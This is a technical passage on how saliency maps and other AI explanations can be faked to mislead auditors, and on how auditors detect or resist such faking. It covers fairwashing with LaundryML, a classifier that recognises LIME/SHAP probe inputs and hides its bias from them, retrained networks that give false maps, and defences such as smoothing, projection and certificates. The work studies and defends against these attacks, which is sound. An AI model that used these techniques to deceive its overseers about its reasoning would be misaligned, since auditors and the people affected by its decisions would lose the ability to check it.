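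A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group the genuine maps for a set of photographs and another group the manipulated ones, with the same labels. They could then ask both groups what they think the classifier relied on, whether they would trust it, and whether they think anyone altered the maps. The last question matters because people who distrust the classifier may have believed a manipulated map rather than noticed the alteration.

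### Can software notice instead?

Schneider and colleagues also built automatic detectors for altered explanations of text. They altered genuine Grad-CAM scores in two ways. Omission sets the scores of chosen words to zero, as a company might do to hide its use of gender. Noise multiplies each score by a random number between $1-k$ and $1+k$, so a larger $k$ distorts the scores more.

The first kind of detector was a neural network trained on examples marked as honest or deceptive, each consisting of the text, the highlights and the reported label. The paper's abstract reports an accuracy above 80 per cent for seemingly minor deception, given enough knowledge of the subject. In the detailed results, accuracy rarely exceeded 60 per cent for very slight alterations, where guessing would give 50, but it exceeded 90 per cent once the alterations were strong enough.

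Training such a detector requires someone who knows which explanations are deceptive. The second kind doesn't. It trains 35 networks to imitate the suspect model's decisions, computes their explanations, and checks whether the suspect's explanations differ from theirs by more than they differ from one another. If a word's honest score is $a$ and the imitators' average score is $m$, then adding noise makes the expected squared difference

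$$(a-m)^2 + \frac{a^2k^2}{3}$$

The first term remains even when the explanation is honest, because the imitators are never perfect copies. The second comes from the deception. With $k = 0.2$ it is only about $0.013a^2$, which ordinary differences between networks can easily hide. With $k = 0.8$ it is 16 times as large, and at that level the method caught all the deceptive models on the film reviews. It also detected small omissions well. Hiding one important word is easier to detect than hiding several minor ones with the same total score, because the differences are squared.

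The method works best when the imitators resemble the suspect model, so the investigator needs a good guess at its design. Detection was also harder on a second dataset of scientific abstracts, where the classifier itself was less accurate.

People can't detect some deceptions without knowing the subject. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match. Its answers are consistent, so only someone who knows what a cat is can tell that they are false.

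## What can an auditor still infer from a saliency map?

An auditor who can't tell whether someone has altered a saliency map can infer that the model relies on the highlighted region only by making two assumptions. The first is that the map came from this model and this image. The second is that a high score means the model relies on a region, rather than that its output is sensitive to small changes there. To conclude anything about the model in general, the auditor also has to assume that other images would give similar maps.

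Auditors often infer that a model ignores a region because the region is dark in the saliency map. For example, an auditor who worries that a chest X-ray classifier reads a hospital's printed tag instead of the lungs will check whether the tag is dark, and if it is, conclude that the model doesn't use it. An auditee can create this impression falsely just by keeping the saliency scores low in that one small area.

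A manipulated map can lead an auditor to wrongly trust a model that relies on the tag, or to wrongly suspect one that relies on the lungs.

Someone whom a model has correctly flagged can benefit if the model's explanation looks wrong. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) describes a security analyst who wants a sound explanation before taking down a website that an AI has flagged as malicious. If the site's owner can make the explanation look wrong, the analyst may dismiss a correct warning.

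### Who can fake what?

What someone can fake depends on what they control. A developer under audit may control everything in this table:

| Control over | Who usually has it | What they can fake |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Whoever supplies it | The map for that image, to make the model look better or worse. The attacks that steer maps best also need the model's weights |
| The model | The developer, often the auditee | The maps for all ordinary images, or only for images with a trigger |
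| The explanation method and its settings | Whoever computes the map | The overall impression, by picking the most convenient of several genuine maps |
| The software that returns the map | An auditee who supplies finished heatmaps | Anything, including a map from another model |

Mia and Pritom also list the auditor among the possible attackers, because an auditor can adjust the settings of an explanation method or explain a substitute model. An auditor paid by the auditee might have a reason to do so.

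Choosing a convenient method is the hardest of these to call cheating, since nobody alters anything. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that lends mainly to one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant either "If you belonged to a different group, you would have received the loan" or "If your income were twice as high, you would have received the loan." Both statements may be true, but only the first reveals that the decision depended on the applicant's group.

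In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) measured how much choice a company has over its explanations. For each applicant in a set of German credit applications, they found more than 100 different statements of the "if your income were higher" kind. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for the two models. A company could train both and submit the one whose explanations suited it better.

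Some explanation methods also compare each case with reference data. In a simple example, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the importance from one feature to another by changing that data. Someone who computes a saliency map with integrated gradients has a similar choice of baseline. An auditor would struggle to object to any of these choices, because there is no correct explanation to compare the results with.

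### How much is an innocent-looking map worth?

Some invented numbers show how the possibility of faking weakens the evidence. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the X-ray classifier uses the tag. If it does, an honest map will still look innocent 10 per cent of the time, because explanation methods make mistakes. If it doesn't, the map will look innocent 95 per cent of the time. After seeing an innocent-looking map, the auditor should believe that the classifier uses the tag with probability

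$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.026$$

An honest map therefore cuts the suspicion from 20 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Now suppose that a share $s$ of the developers whose models use the tag can fake an innocent-looking map, and always do. The 0.10 in the formula becomes $0.10 + 0.90s$. The same method gives the probability after a suspicious map, one that highlights the tag:

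| Share of offenders who fake | Suspicion after an innocent-looking map | Suspicion after a suspicious map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 82% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 80% |
| Half | 12.6% | 69% |
| All | 20.8% | 0% |

If every offender fakes, an innocent-looking map slightly raises suspicion, because offenders always produce one and sound models occasionally don't. A suspicious map would then show that the model is sound, since only an honest developer would have let the auditor see it. Even if only one offender in ten fakes, the suspicion that remains after an innocent-looking map is nearly double what it would be if none did.

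Looking at more maps helps little if offenders may be faking them. If all the maps are honest and their errors are independent, a second innocent-looking map cuts the suspicion from 2.6 to 0.3 per cent. If half the offenders fake their maps, the second map cuts the suspicion only from 12.6 to 12.3 per cent, because a developer who has retrained the model can produce a second false map as easily as the first.

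False alarms similarly weaken the evidence from a suspicious map. Suppose that developers of faulty models don't manipulate their maps, but a competitor can supply altered images that make one sound model in ten produce a suspicious map. The probability that a model with a suspicious map is faulty then falls from 82 to 61 per cent.

In a real audit, nobody knows what share of offenders fake their saliency maps. The auditor has to estimate it from what the auditee controls and stands to gain.

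### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the explanation to be right, as when developers look for faults in their own model. In an adversarial context, the party providing it would lose if the explanation revealed a problem. A bank that has rejected a loan application, for example, has no incentive to help the applicant prove discrimination.

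Several experiments have tested what a company could do in an adversarial context. They use tables of personal records or insurance data rather than images, but two of them exploit a weakness that saliency maps share.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a group of people who complain about a model's decisions and demand an explanation. The company answers with a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model but treats people more equally than the model does. To find one, the researchers wrote LaundryML, a program that searches for rule lists with a low value of

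$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they get a favourable answer, and $K$ is the number of rules. The company sets $\beta$ and $\lambda$, gets dozens of rule lists, and picks one.

One model, trained on census data, predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its unfairness between men and women was 0.13. The best rule list explaining it had an unfairness of only 0.058 and agreed with the model for 91 per cent of people. For a model that predicts reoffending, unfairness was 0.17 in the model and 0.080 in the rule list, but the two agreed only 75 per cent of the time. An auditor who checked the agreement might well reject that second explanation.

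Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction in the census data, LaundryML found a rule list that made the same prediction as the model and was perfectly fair among the people most similar to her. Saliency maps also explain one decision at a time, so an auditor who sees only a few of them can't check whether they are consistent with one another.

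Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, left the explanation method alone and changed the model. LIME and SHAP both create artificial variants of a person's record and watch how the prediction changes. Many of these variants don't look like real records, so a model can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a classifier $e$ from a biased rule $f$ and a harmless rule $\psi$:

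$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In their tests, $f$ used only race or gender. Real people get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly sample outputs from the harmless rule. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the change. Afterwards, it gave race zero and assigned the 0.42 to a meaningless feature that the researchers had added.

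| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with the biased rule in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Fooled" here means that race or gender was no longer the most important feature when $\psi$ used a single feature. The last column shows that, in the SHAP attack on the crime data, the classifier did not follow the biased rule for a quarter of the new cases. It had mistaken real records for artificial ones. The attack on SHAP therefore hid the bias partly by making the model less biased. The attack on LIME did not reduce the bias, since the classifier followed the biased rule every time.

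LIME's altered photographs look unnatural too, so a developer could probably build an image classifier on the same principle. Slack and colleagues didn't test this and left gradient-based methods for later work.

The insurance industry often uses partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To find the value for age $a$, the method gives every customer that age and averages the predictions:

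$$\mathrm{PD}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is everything else in customer $i$'s record. Setting $a$ to 20 creates some records of 20-year-olds with decades of driving experience. Almost no such customers exist, so a company can change the model's predictions for them without affecting its business.

In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025 under a different title), Xin, Hooker and Huang trained a model on 14 features to predict how often customers make insurance claims, then altered it so that the plot for the driver's age looked neutral. Huang and Hooker report in an article for the Wharton School that the predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same.

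Both attacks hide the bias by changing how the model treats inputs that don't occur in practice. A developer can use the same method to train an image classifier to produce false gradient maps.

### Should the auditor ignore the explanation?

Bordt and colleagues call a company's explanations useless to an examiner who is able to check them. To check whether an explanation matches the model at all, the examiner has to be able to submit cases and see the decisions. An examiner who can do that can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups, and no longer needs the explanation.

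This is convincing for tables of personal records. The classifiers that fooled LIME would fail a simple comparison of their predictions for Black and white defendants. Huang and Hooker similarly advise companies to examine a model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands.

The argument is weaker for images. Bordt and colleagues limit their technical discussion to tables, where attributes such as age and gender have their own columns. Because a photograph doesn't list cues such as clouds or printed tags in this way, the auditor has to think of a cue before testing it. A saliency map can suggest one, as it did for the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. But a dishonest auditee will not supply a map that highlights the cue it wants to hide. The auditor therefore has to compute the maps, and even then the model can be retrained so that its maps don't highlight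 the cue.

### Can an auditor detect fairwashing?

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect. They found that a fairwashed explanation can also justify later decisions about people outside the original group, and that an explanation made for one model can work for another. A false explanation therefore may not fail when an auditor tries it on new cases.

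Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, are more optimistic. They assume that the company explains its model with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. They first prove that even an honest surrogate makes an unfair model look fairer than it is, except in trivial cases.

Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. In both groups, a surrogate built honestly approves 90 per cent of the people the bank approved and 10 per cent of those it rejected. It approves 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women overall. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 just because the surrogate makes mistakes, so a smaller gap doesn't prove dishonesty.

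A company that wants to close the gap completely has to distribute the mistakes unevenly:

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals copied, men | 90% | 80% |
| Approvals copied, women | 90% | 95% |
| Rejected men it approves | 10% | 5% |
| Rejected women it approves | 10% | 20% |
| Men approved overall | 58% | 50% |
| Women approved overall | 42% | 50% |
| Agreement with the bank | 90% | 86% |

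The fairwashed surrogate's pattern of mistakes looks suspicious, even though its 86 per cent agreement with the original model wouldn't. The surrogate is too strict with men and too lenient with women. The researchers' detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much the pattern of mistakes differs between the two groups. It needs only the predictions of the surrogate and the original model for the people who asked for the audit. In tests on three data sets, the difference was much larger for fairwashed surrogates than for those that weren't fairwashed. A company trying to evade the detector could not get the difference below 10 percentage points.

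FRAUD-Detect can't check a saliency map, because a heatmap makes no predictions to compare with the model's. It also detects dishonest explanations rather than unfair models. An auditor who has the bank's decisions and knows each applicant's gender can calculate the 60 and 40 per cent directly, whatever the surrogate predicts. But the people who ask for an audit may not be representative of all applicants, which limits both comparisons.

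### What does the law require?

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with explaining a system's output or decisions, but neither mentions saliency maps or sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

Under Article 13 of the Act, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where deployers are the companies that use the system (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). This requirement doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

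When a deployer makes a decision about someone, Article 86 lets that person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, except safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Article 86* page has the current text.

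It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on the Act's wording it already applies. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right before then.

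Article 86 will not apply to many saliency maps, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. A system that reads medical scans and is high-risk only because it is a medical device comes under Annex I instead.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A false explanation would defeat that purpose, but Article 86 doesn't specify how to check whether an explanation is true. Technical standards could provide a method for the Act's high-risk requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

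The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues criticised the law for not making clear what this means technically. They found that the AI Act, then still a draft, contained no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the final Act now requires explanations of some decisions, usually in the kind of adversarial context that worried them.

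### Are there any real cases?

Researchers made all the manipulated saliency maps described so far, and none of their papers reports one from a real audit, court case or hospital. The fairwashing experiments use real data but imaginary companies. Mia and Pritom test their attacks on real cybersecurity data sets but do not examine incidents in which someone used such attacks.

Real cases may still exist without being known. A company that fakes its maps has a strong reason to hide it, and the best attacks leave the labels and the accuracy almost unchanged, so auditors may have nothing to prompt them to look for manipulation, and they won't find it unless they look. The experiments are good evidence that manipulation is possible, but they provide no estimate of how common it is, which an auditor would need to calculate how likely it is that a given map was faked.

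### Where maps remain useful

Bordt and colleagues still consider explanations useful for finding faults in models, for scientific discovery, and in other situations where everyone shares a goal. A developer who examines their own model has no reason to fake the map, so in the invented example they can use the first row of the table, where an innocent-looking map reduces the suspicion to 2.6 per cent.

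The reply is sound, but it depends on the developer's motive and on who has had access to the network. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a company that works closely with doctors to build a system for detecting skin cancer. Both want correct diagnoses, but the company also wants to sell the system, and a map that neatly covers the lesion helps it do that. Even a developer with no motive to deceive may have downloaded the network from someone who wanted to deceive and built a backdoor into it.

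Saliency maps can mislead even when no one has manipulated them. The 10 per cent error rate in the example does not come from manipulation, and the auditor may not know the rate for a real explanation method on a real model.

An auditor can still learn something from a map that an interested party supplies, particularly if the map counts against that party. If the auditee's own heatmap highlights the printed tag, the map is unlikely to be faked, unless the auditee is incompetent or someone else supplied the image. The auditor can then test whether the model relies on the tag, for instance by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes. If the heatmap highlights only the lungs, the auditor has learned little and should test the tag anyway.

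## Which checks and defences catch or prevent a manipulated map?

An auditor who suspects that a photograph was altered can ask for the original file and compute its map. If the original's map is bright on the truck and the supplied copy's map is bright on the cloud, a change in the copy moved the bright region. An attacker who knows about this check can do little except tamper with the original as well. Compression and resizing also change pixel values, so a difference between the two files doesn't prove intent to deceive.

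To detect model manipulation, an auditor would need an earlier version of the network; the original photograph doesn't help. With a backdoor, the original photograph helps only if someone added the trigger to it later.

### Checks with the image and the model in hand

If the auditor doesn't have the original image, they can add faint random noise to the suspect image several times and recompute the map each time. The perturbation in the truck attack was tuned to one exact image, so noise may spoil its effect. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise also disturbs genuine maps, so it makes more sense to average the noisy maps and measure something coarser than single pixels, such as the share of importance that falls on the cloud. The auditor also needs to know how often untouched photographs fail this check.

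An attacker who expects added noise can search for a perturbation that still works on noisy copies. A manipulated model may pass the noise check without any extra effort. In the invented classifier with the score $2t + 10(c - 0.5b)$, the derivatives are the same for every image, so adding noise does not move the map off the cloud.

Comparing several explanation methods works best when the attacker targeted only one of them, because attacks often carry over poorly to other methods. The methods measure different things and often disagree about ordinary images, so disagreement doesn't prove tampering. An attacker who knows which methods the auditor will use can also target all of them, so manipulated maps may still agree. Anders and colleagues trained a network whose maps showed the number 42 under three methods.

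Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

Guided backpropagation does badly on this test, so Lu and colleagues left it out of their experiments. They grouped it with edge detectors as a method whose output doesn't depend on the classifier. They also mention a later finding that layer-wise relevance propagation ignores the weights of certain layers.

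Failing a weight randomisation test is a good reason to reject an explanation method, but the test gives little evidence about whether a particular map has been manipulated. Suppose an auditor randomises the weights of a network that someone has trained to highlight clouds. The highlight disappears because it came from the weights, so the method passes. The same happens with an altered photograph, because its perturbation only works on the original weights. An attacker doesn't need to prepare for this test. A method can also pass and still be wrong about which parts of the image the network relies on, as the simple gradient is in the truck examples.

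For a manipulated model, the removal test remains the most direct of the checks available, provided that the edited images look like real ones.

### Smoothing the explanation

The auditor can also compute a map that is harder to move in the first place. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies. In the earlier classifier with the score $3t + 0.05\sin(200c)$, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ changes the cloud's derivative from $10\cos(200c)$ to an average of

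$$10\cos(200c)\; e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$, or about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the last factor is about 0.0003. The ripple's ups and downs cancel, so the cloud's derivative in the altered image shrinks from 10 to 0.003 in size. The truck's derivative stays at 3, so the map returns to the truck.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a method called beta-smoothing, which applies the curvature theorem and takes less computation. The auditor replaces each ReLU with softplus, as the attackers do, but with a much lower $\beta$. The researchers find that a value of around 1 works well. At that value, the slope of softplus rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 as a neuron's input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, compared with 0.27 to 0.73 at $\beta = 10$. A small change in the image therefore can't switch the neuron's contribution on or off.

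For a single neuron, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is equivalent to replacing ReLU with softplus. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ is $w$ when $w \cdot x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the average is $w$ times the probability that $w \cdot x$ is positive after noise is added. That probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $w \cdot x$ increases, and for noise with a suitable bell-shaped distribution, it equals the slope of softplus. More noise corresponds to a lower $\beta$. The proof covers only one layer, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods also give similar-looking maps for deep networks.

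Beta-smoothing and SmoothGrad both recovered the original maps from manipulated images when the attacker had targeted the unsmoothed method. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the smoothed methods directly, the two were about equally robust, and still substantially more robust than the unsmoothed versions. Beta-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 copies.

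Smoothing is less reliable against model manipulation. Heo and colleagues trained a network that gives false SmoothGrad maps, though an auditor might have noticed the loss of accuracy. Smoothing also removes only rapid changes in the gradient, and the gradient of the classifier $2t + 10(c - 0.5b)$ has none.

DANCE, a method from Lu and colleagues, also combines several copies of the image, but it makes these copies, called decoys, by changing small patches as much as it can while keeping the activity at one of the network's inner layers almost the same. Each pixel's importance is the difference between its highest and lowest scores across the decoys. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attack changes these importance values no more than it changes the underlying map.

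However, Lu and colleagues show that DANCE's score depends mainly on the Hessian, and therefore on how much the derivatives vary. The score can no longer be interpreted as a gradient would be. In a linear model the derivatives are constant, so with the simple gradient as the underlying method, every pixel would get a score of zero, including those that decide the label.

### Averaging several methods

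Rieger and Hansen suggest averaging the maps from different explanation methods. Suppose four methods each give the truck 80 per cent of the importance and the cloud 5 per cent, and an attacker swaps these figures in one map. The average still gives the truck about 61 per cent and the cloud about 24 per cent. Baniecki and Biecek give an example where the map from guided backpropagation copies the attacker's target, while the mean of three other methods stays close to the original.

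The arithmetic assumes that the other three maps don't move. They are more likely to move if all four use the same gradients, or if the attacker targets the average itself. Averaging also doesn't help much when a developer has trained the network to fool several methods.

### Keeping only the directions found in real data

Anders and colleagues designed a defence specifically for model manipulation. Their attack hides false importance in directions in which real images never vary, so the defence removes those components by projecting the map onto the directions in which real images vary.

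In the classifier $2t + 10(c - 0.5b)$, the brightness of a real cloud's top, $b$, and underside, $c$, can only rise or fall together, with $c$ moving half as far. The derivatives for $b$ and $c$ are −5 and 10, so along this direction the score changes by

$$-5 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5 = 0$$

In the projected map, all of the saliency falls on the truck and none on the cloud. Anders and colleagues report that projected maps are significantly harder to manipulate, based on both theory and experiments.

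To get past the projection, a developer has to put the false importance into a direction in which real images vary. This normally changes the predictions on real images, but a fast ripple can keep the change very small. The ripple $0.05\sin(200c)$ from the first truck example would survive the projection if the brightness of clouds varies freely in real photographs. Smoothing removes only the ripple and projection removes only the off-surface term, so an auditor would want to use both.

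The auditor also has to work out which directions lie along the surface of real images, for example from the differences between an image and similar images. This requires a good dataset that the auditee didn't choose, and is probably much harder for varied photographs than for handwritten digits. If the photograph itself has been altered, projection removes only the part of the change in the gradient that lies off the surface.

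### Training a steadier model

Developers can also protect a model against altered images by changing how they train it, but this doesn't stop a dishonest developer, who can skip that training or train the model to produce false maps instead.

Adversarial training is the standard way to protect a classifier's labels. At each step, the training software searches for the small perturbation of each image that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

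$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification error. The map does not appear in this formula, so *Robust Attribution Regularization* adapts the idea to the map by training the network so that its integrated gradients stay the same under such perturbations.

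A curvature penalty targets the cause of the problem by adding the size of the Hessian to the training loss. In the ripple example, the cloud's entry in the Hessian is −2,000 although the ripple changes the score by at most 0.05, so even a weak penalty would push training to remove the ripple. The Hessian has about 23 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image, so later work by Dombrowski and colleagues approximates its size. Baniecki and Biecek report that networks with smoother surfaces are less vulnerable to attacks that transfer between gradient-based methods.

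Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, point out that earlier smoothness methods didn't account for the normalisation that people apply before displaying a map. Suppose an attack changes the gradient for truck and cloud from (3, 1) to (1, 3). If training makes all gradients ten times smaller, the attack changes it from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3). The distance between the two gradients is a tenth of what it was, but the normalised heatmap still moves from 75 per cent truck to 75 per cent cloud. Joo and colleagues penalise the angle between gradients instead, because scaling doesn't affect it.

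Chen, Guo and colleagues argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and may start an arms race with attackers. They instead train networks so that the most important features stay at the top of the ranking.

### Does adversarial training steady the map?

Researchers disagree about whether protecting a model's label from manipulation also protects its saliency map. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gives robust explanations without a separate defence. But Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, observed that standard adversarial training did not make saliency maps robust. Tiejin Chen, who analysed networks trained to different degrees of robustness,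 similarly concludes that flattening the loss around each image protects the label but is the wrong way to protect the explanation.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found evidence for both sides. They trained networks with and without adversarial training on three datasets of small or mid-sized images: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When they added random noise to the images, the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less. But those maps did worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. A high value means the map changes a lot while the scores barely change, which is what an attacker wants.

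Bhusal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adding a smoothing block after the first block of the network. The smoothing block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. This is meant to suppress sharp local changes in the network's activity that would make the gradient jump.

The table gives the results for simple gradient maps. Lower instability is better.

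| Data set | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

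Smoothing undid most of the damage on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues give two different values for the smoothed network with integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, 4.36 and 4.16. The ordinary network scored 4.25, so it's unclear whether smoothing made these maps steadier than the ordinary network's or only reduced the damage.

Relative output stability is also a ratio, and adversarial training is designed to reduce its denominator, the change in the scores. If training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the scores to a third, the ratio rises by half even though the map is steadier. This could explain why the same networks did better under noise and worse on the ratio. Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps with random noise rather than with attacks designed to move them, so we can't infer from their results how well these networks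 would resist the truck attack.

In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated simple gradient maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarial ones and 3.14 with smoothing, although the adversarial networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on both data sets. Some students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better. The ratings are good evidence that the maps became more plausible, but not that they reflect the network's computation more accurately.

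Adversarial training makes maps look cleaner partly because it concentrates the importance on fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain this concentration mathematically in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. In a linear model, changing every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such changes therefore penalises that sum, and such penalties tend to push many weights to zero. They prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many images and many neurons. Their explanation doesn't address how hard the maps are to manipulate.

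Carbone and colleagues instead average the relevance maps of many networks, drawing each network's weights from a probability distribution fitted to the training data. In their theory, with unlimited data and very wide networks, the gradients that point off the surface of real images cancel in the average. On two collections of small greyscale images, they found these averages considerably more stable than a single network's maps, even under direct attack.

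### Can a steadier map be less faithful?

No perturbation can change a blank heatmap, so stability is useful only if the map still reflects the model. Tan and Tian argue that making an explanation more robust can make it less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network rather than the original network's gradient at the original image. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) describes this blurred version as a surrogate that lacks some of the fine detail the real network uses. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) finds a similar trade-off for stability across networks trained on different samples of data. More smoothing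 makes these networks' maps more alike but takes them further from the original gradient.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the map should be faithful to, as the ripple example shows. The last row takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging rather than after. Both averages use noise with $\sigma = 0.02$.

| Method | Truck's share, original image | Truck's share, altered image |
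|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 100% | 23% |
| Average of signed gradients | 100% | 99.9% |
| Average of absolute gradients | 32% | 32% |

The average of signed gradients is badly wrong about local sensitivity in the altered image, where the cloud's derivative really is larger than the truck's. But it is almost exactly right about reliance, which is what an auditor usually wants to know, so in this case smoothing made the map both steadier and more useful. The average of absolute gradients is just as steady, so an auditor who measured only stability couldn't tell the two averages apart. It is wrong about reliance for both images, though, because the ripple's positive and negative slopes no longer cancel.

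The example favours smoothing because the fine detail in its score is irrelevant. If a classifier did depend on a fine texture, smoothing could hide that dependence.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, which approximates the median of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Experiments don't settle whether MeTFA makes maps more faithful, because the result depends on the test. It slightly lowered the scores of some explanation methods on standard faithfulness tests but raised them significantly on robust versions of the same tests.

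### What a certificate guarantees

Researchers have mostly tested defences against known attacks, so a better attack might succeed. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change some stated property of the map. Even an attacker who knows about the certificate would need a larger perturbation to change that property.

Levine and colleagues certify how many of a map's top $K$ pixels must stay in the top $K$. They first tried a version of SmoothGrad, but its guarantees were too weak to be useful, even with 8,192 noisy copies of the image. One reason is that the average map has to be estimated from a limited number of copies. With the usual 50, two pixels' scores would have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the method could guarantee which would stay ahead.

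They then simplified the maps. Sparsified SmoothGrad gives the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy a 1 and all the others a 0, so a pixel's average score is the share of copies in which it came near the top. Pixels that are nearly always near the top end up far ahead of those that rarely are. A theorem, adapted from work on certifying labels, converts the gap between two pixels into a guarantee about their order. Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest average score, $\rho$ the size of the perturbation, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels will stay there if

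$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_{[2K-i]}$$

For example, take $K = 1{,}000$ and $i = 700$. If more than 300 of the top 1,000 pixels dropped out, more than 300 others would replace them. Some pixel from the first 700 would then fall behind some pixel originally ranked below 1,300. This can't happen if the gap between the values at ranks 700 and 1,300 is large enough. The full method also allows for error in estimating the averages, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

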